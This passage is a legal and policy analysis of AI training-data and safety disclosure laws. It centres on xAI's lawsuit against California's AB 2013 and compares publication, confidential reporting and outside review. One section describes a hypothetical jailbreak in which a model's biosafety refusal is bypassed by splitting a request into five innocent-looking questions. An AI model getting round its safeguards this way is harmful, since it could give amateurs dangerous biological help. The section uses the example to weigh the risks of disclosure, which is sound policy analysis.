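xAI's main attack is on the fourth premise. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

A trade secret is information that its owner has tried to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it, so it loses that value once it is public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it.

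xAI claims secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size, and its methods for cleaning them. It gives the example of legal data. Most developers might think of collecting rulings from court websites, but one that also used a less obvious archive could train a better model, and its rivals would copy it as soon as they learned the name. The company says it protects this information with confidentiality agreements and by limiting which employees can see each dataset.

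xAI argues first that AB 2013 takes its property outright by destroying its right to keep others out. Hattingh knows of no case in which that argument has succeeded for trade secrets. xAI's second, more conventional argument relies on a test in which courts decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking by weighing the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected the law not to interfere with the property.

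On the last point, xAI says it began investing in early 2023, before the bill was introduced. But the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 in 2025. It therefore knew about the duty before launching those models and could, in principle, have kept them out of California. xAI's argument is stronger for Grok 1 and Grok 2, which came out before the signing, because the law also covers releases since January 2022.

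California replied that the law doesn't require developers to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). Hattingh's example supports the state, since a developer with a clever method of filtering data can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. The reply is good for methods but weaker for sources, because in xAI's legal example the name of the archive is the secret.

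The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, raises a moral objection. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) points out that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. This doesn't settle the legal question, since courts have accepted that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret.

xAI had in fact already published a short summary that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. It went to court because it feared that the state would demand more.

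### The claim that California is compelling speech

The First Amendment protects a company's choice to speak or not to speak. How hard a disclosure law is to defend depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
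| *Zauderer*, for factual product information | The information is factual and uncontroversial, the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and the burden is not undue |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that California is dictating the content of its speech and trying to influence what its models say, because supporters of the bill hoped disclosure would expose biased data. xAI also suggests that developers might drop datasets that they fear the state will consider biased. It adds that the law is too vague to obey, since a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages.

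Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts his order. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they inform people about a product they might use, and that nothing in the law's text was aimed at controlling models' output. He wrote that a consumer might want to know whether a model had been trained on medical data, and that there is nothing political about that. On vagueness, he noted that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

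He applied the middle test, *Central Hudson*, and found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. Evidence might still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to. The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

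xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The case in the lower court is on hold and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so even a win for California would leave the constitutional claims undecided.

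California's best defence of AB 2013 is that a general description is enough to comply. The more firmly the state insists on this, the safer the law becomes in court, but the less it obliges anyone to reveal. If California instead demanded the name of every source, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's claims would be much stronger.

### What the case could mean for safety disclosures

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that if courts accepted xAI's free-speech arguments, those arguments would also call into question SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Hattingh thinks those two laws are more secure against a trade-secrets claim because they let developers redact trade secrets and concern disasters that could kill many people.

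However, safety framework requirements may be more vulnerable to free speech challenges than training summary requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. The court distinguished between a company's existing policies, which are facts about its service, and its opinions on contested subjects. The number of images in a dataset is plainly a fact, but a developer's explanation of how much catastrophic risk it will accept is closer to an opinion. SB 53 doesn't dictate what that explanation must say, which helps the state's case, but no court seems to have ruled on the question.

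The Supreme Court could change the rules for all of these laws. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on reporting drug prices, and Bernal relied on that decision. Drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists two questions in their petition: how strictly courts should review such reporting duties, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect their trade secrets to stay secret. On 22 June the Court asked for the federal government's view, a step it takes in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). A win for the drug companies would weaken California's position but not necessarily defeat it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that two older Ninth Circuit decisions support AB 2013 independently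 of the Oregon decision.

### Test results that would help an attacker

Mark and Scher recount how physicists withheld several papers in 1940 for fear of helping Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer, which the published figure could have corrected. They turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

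An AI test can produce something comparable. Suppose testers find that a model refuses to help with a failed virus experiment, but gives expert advice if the user divides the problem into five innocent-looking questions. A report that printed the questions would give an amateur a working way to get that advice until the developer fixed the fault, and the developer could not fix every copy if the model's weights were already public.

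But secrecy does more harm in this case than it did in 1940. Few people needed the graphite result to protect themselves, whereas other developers may have the same fault in their models and can't look for it unless somebody tells them about it. Most of the danger also lies in the five questions, so the public could learn that the model failed a test of its biological safeguards without learning how.

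Even a carefully drafted disclosure law can't fully control what attackers read. The law can exempt dangerous details, but the government would find it hard to stop a developer from publishing them voluntarily. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a ban on publishing AI research only if the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### What the paperwork costs

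xAI told the court that AB 2013 might require "substantial time and resources" and that the cost rises with the age of the model, but it gave no figure. The clearest official estimate remains the Bureau of Industry and Security's for its proposed 2024 rule, which works out at about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At $500 an hour, a plausible rate for a lawyer, each would spend about $167,000 a year. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the minimum for most duties under SB 53, would be spending 0.03 per cent of it.

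The objection that disclosure requires too much paperwork is weak for the largest developers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a news report that valued the combined xAI and SpaceX at $1.25 trillion, and points to the lengthy documents that developers already publish.

The objection is stronger for small companies, because AB 2013 has no size threshold. A five-person firm that adapts someone else's model might spend 40 hours on a summary, which would cost $20,000 at the same rate, and have little to report beyond its own fine-tuning data. Lawmakers could exempt such firms without losing much information.

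### Three ways to disclose

A law can require developers to publish information, report it to officials in confidence, or open their records and models to an outside body that publishes only its conclusion. xAI's objections apply much more strongly to some of these designs than to others.

| | Publication | Confidential reporting | Outside review with a published conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Lost, unless the developer may redact them | Safe if officials prevent leaks | Safe if the reviewer prevents leaks |
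| Free speech | Strongest objection | Probably weaker, but unsettled | Probably weakest, since the reviewer does the public speaking |
| Attackers | Can read every detail published | Must steal the reports | Learn only the conclusion |
| Who can check the evidence | Anyone | Officials | The reviewer |
| Main practical cost | Writing and legal review | The same, plus expert officials to read the reports | Reviewers' time, and too few reviewers |

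Hattingh suggests that controlled disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's interest in training data. Reporting only to regulators would remove much of the trade-secrets objection, but not necessarily the speech objection. The Oregon dispute, for example, began with a duty to report to a state agency, and the drug companies want the Supreme Court to review such duties more strictly. Confidential reporting is also least useful to people who distrust the officials.

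Outside review comes closest to what xAI told the court consumers find useful, which makes it harder for the company to call the results worthless. For the model that answers five innocent-looking questions, a reviewer could announce that the safeguards had failed and give the details privately to the developer, the government and other companies with similar models. The drawback is that attackers would learn the model was worth trying, though they would still have to find the method themselves. In a case like graphite, even announcing the result would be too risky, because the secret is that graphite works.

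A reviewer's published conclusion would do little for a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books, because a general assurance that the company handles copyright responsibly gives her nothing to take to a lawyer. It also wouldn't help a researcher who thinks the reviewer misread the evidence. A law that relied on outside review would therefore still need to make developers publish the facts that help readers but are of little use to attackers, such as which version of the model the reviewer examined, how long the review took and what the developer refused to show.
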